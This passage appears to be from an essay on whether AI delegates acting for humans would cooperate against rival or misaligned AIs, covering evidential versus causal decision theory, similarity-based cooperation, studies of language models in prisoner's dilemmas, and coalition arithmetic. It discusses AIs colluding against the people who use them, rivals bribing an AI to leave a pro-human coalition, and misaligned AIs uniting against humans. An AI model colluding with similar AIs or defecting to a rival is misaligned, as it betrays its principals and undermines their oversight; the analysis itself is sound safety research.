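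Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give A the most reason to expect a good outcome, which here is refusing. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and since A's refusal doesn't cause B to refuse, it recommends signing.

Delegates from different makers wouldn't be exact copies. Suppose B decides the same way as A with probability b, and otherwise signs. A then gets 1 by signing and 2b on average by refusing, so it should refuse if b is above 50%. The required probability rises with more delegates. If refusing pays off only when everyone does it, and each of the others independently matches A with probability b, three delegates need b to be above 71% and ten need it above 93%.

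Human principals could also get this kind of cooperation without settling the philosophical dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each principal submits a policy whose only input is a number measuring how different the two policies are. In the simplest version, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

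Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each side, mutual defection is worth 1, and a side that defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both principals choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its threshold to 0.9, its policy defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2. But the two policies are now 0.1 apart, so the other policy defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first principal's average payoff by 0.3. So neither principal has a reason to change its threshold, even if it cares only about what its choice causes.

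Always defecting is also stable, so the policies could settle on that instead. When the researchers trained randomly initialized neural networks to do their best against each other, the networks generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation. Principals who wanted cooperative delegates would therefore have to train them to cooperate.

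Today's language models don't cooperate reliably without help. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models with stronger reasoning contributed less to a common pool. Cooperation also depends on who made the model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time, and Google's 8–57%. Delegates from different makers could therefore make many of the same mistakes but differ in their willingness to cooperate.

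Telling models that they are similar can greatly change their behaviour. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the table above, and told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity and never at higher similarity. When mutual cooperation was worth much more, several models began to cooperate at much lower similarity, as the arithmetic predicts. They cooperated less when there was more than one other player.

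Gemini and Claude relied too heavily on the similarity score, cooperating even when it supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also overestimated how similar they were. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the models captured only about 2% of the possible gain from cooperation. When each model judged the similarity for itself after seeing the other's answers and explanations, they captured about 62%. The overestimate raised their gains, but a rival could exploit it by pretending to be similar.

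Most of these were small, cheap models. Better ones may check such claims more carefully, and may also be more open to the underlying argument. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) study agents that infer how similar they are from their past interactions instead of being given a similarity score.

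The biggest problem is that humanity's delegates may reason like their rivals as well as like each other. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions matched their own as with a copy of themselves. If a delegate's loyalty to its allies is evidence that they will be loyal too, then its willingness to keep a promise to a similar rival is evidence that the rival will keep its promise. So similarity can strengthen the alliance, but it can also make a separate deal with a rival look safer.

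Delegates would still have this problem if they could read each other's code. If each cooperated only with programs identical to its own, delegates from different makers wouldn't cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more flexible program that cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. It would cooperate with a rival running the same program, whatever the rival's goals, because it responds to how the other will act.

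The delegates' principals also still have different interests. Suppose mutual refusal is worth only 1.2 to B, perhaps because its country would get a small part of whatever the humans kept. B should then refuse only if A is more than 83% likely to decide the same way. If each delegate put the chance of the other deciding the same way at 70%, A would refuse and B would sign, despite reasoning the same way. And if the delegates did cooperate without being told to, their principals might not like the result. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AIs may collude against the people who use them.

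### Would partly aligned AIs rally round humans?

Some optimists think that many AIs might be partly aligned, and that the AIs would naturally unite around some shared concern for humans. On this view, misaligned AIs want different things and have little in common, so they could form a counter-coalition only out of necessity. The optimists compare this to the Second World War, with democracy as the Allies' common ground.

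One pessimist had argued that misaligned AIs would join forces against humans. The pessimist conceded that the optimists' case was stronger than the argument originally under attack, but doubted that weaker peoples had often gained by choosing sides among colonisers. The concession is reasonable because the pessimist had assumed that every AI was misaligned, while the optimists' case needs several partly aligned AIs with substantial power.

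Even modest alignment could give separate delegates a common goal. Suppose three AIs together control 40 units of resources, and each cares 30% about human welfare and 70% about a private goal that nobody else shares. If they spend everything on human welfare, each scores 0.3 × 40 = 12. If they divide the resources equally and pursue their private goals, each scores only 0.7 × 13.3, or about 9.3, so all three prefer to help humans.

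But a rival can still get one of them to leave the coalition. Suppose the coalition's share would fall from 40 units to 30 if one AI left. That AI would lose 0.3 × 10 = 3. If the rival gives it 5 units for its private goal, it gains 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so it leaves. The rival takes 10 units from the coalition and gives 5 to the AI, which leaves the rival 5 units better off. In this example, the rival can gain from such an offer whenever the AI cares less about humans than about its private goal. The AIs would therefore still need a pact, even though they agreed on what to do.

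AI delegates trained in similar ways could also share the same distorted concern for human welfare, such as a desire for people to say they are satisfied. They could unite around that more easily than around what people really want.

The Second World War is also an awkward precedent. The Soviet Union, one of the most important Allies, was not a democracy. It had a non-aggression pact with Germany until Germany invaded it in 1941, and its alliance with Britain and the United States broke down soon after they won. A common enemy held the Allies together at least as much as common values did. Partly aligned AIs might stay united against a dangerous rival for the same reason, but humans would have to worry about what those AIs would do once the rival was gone.
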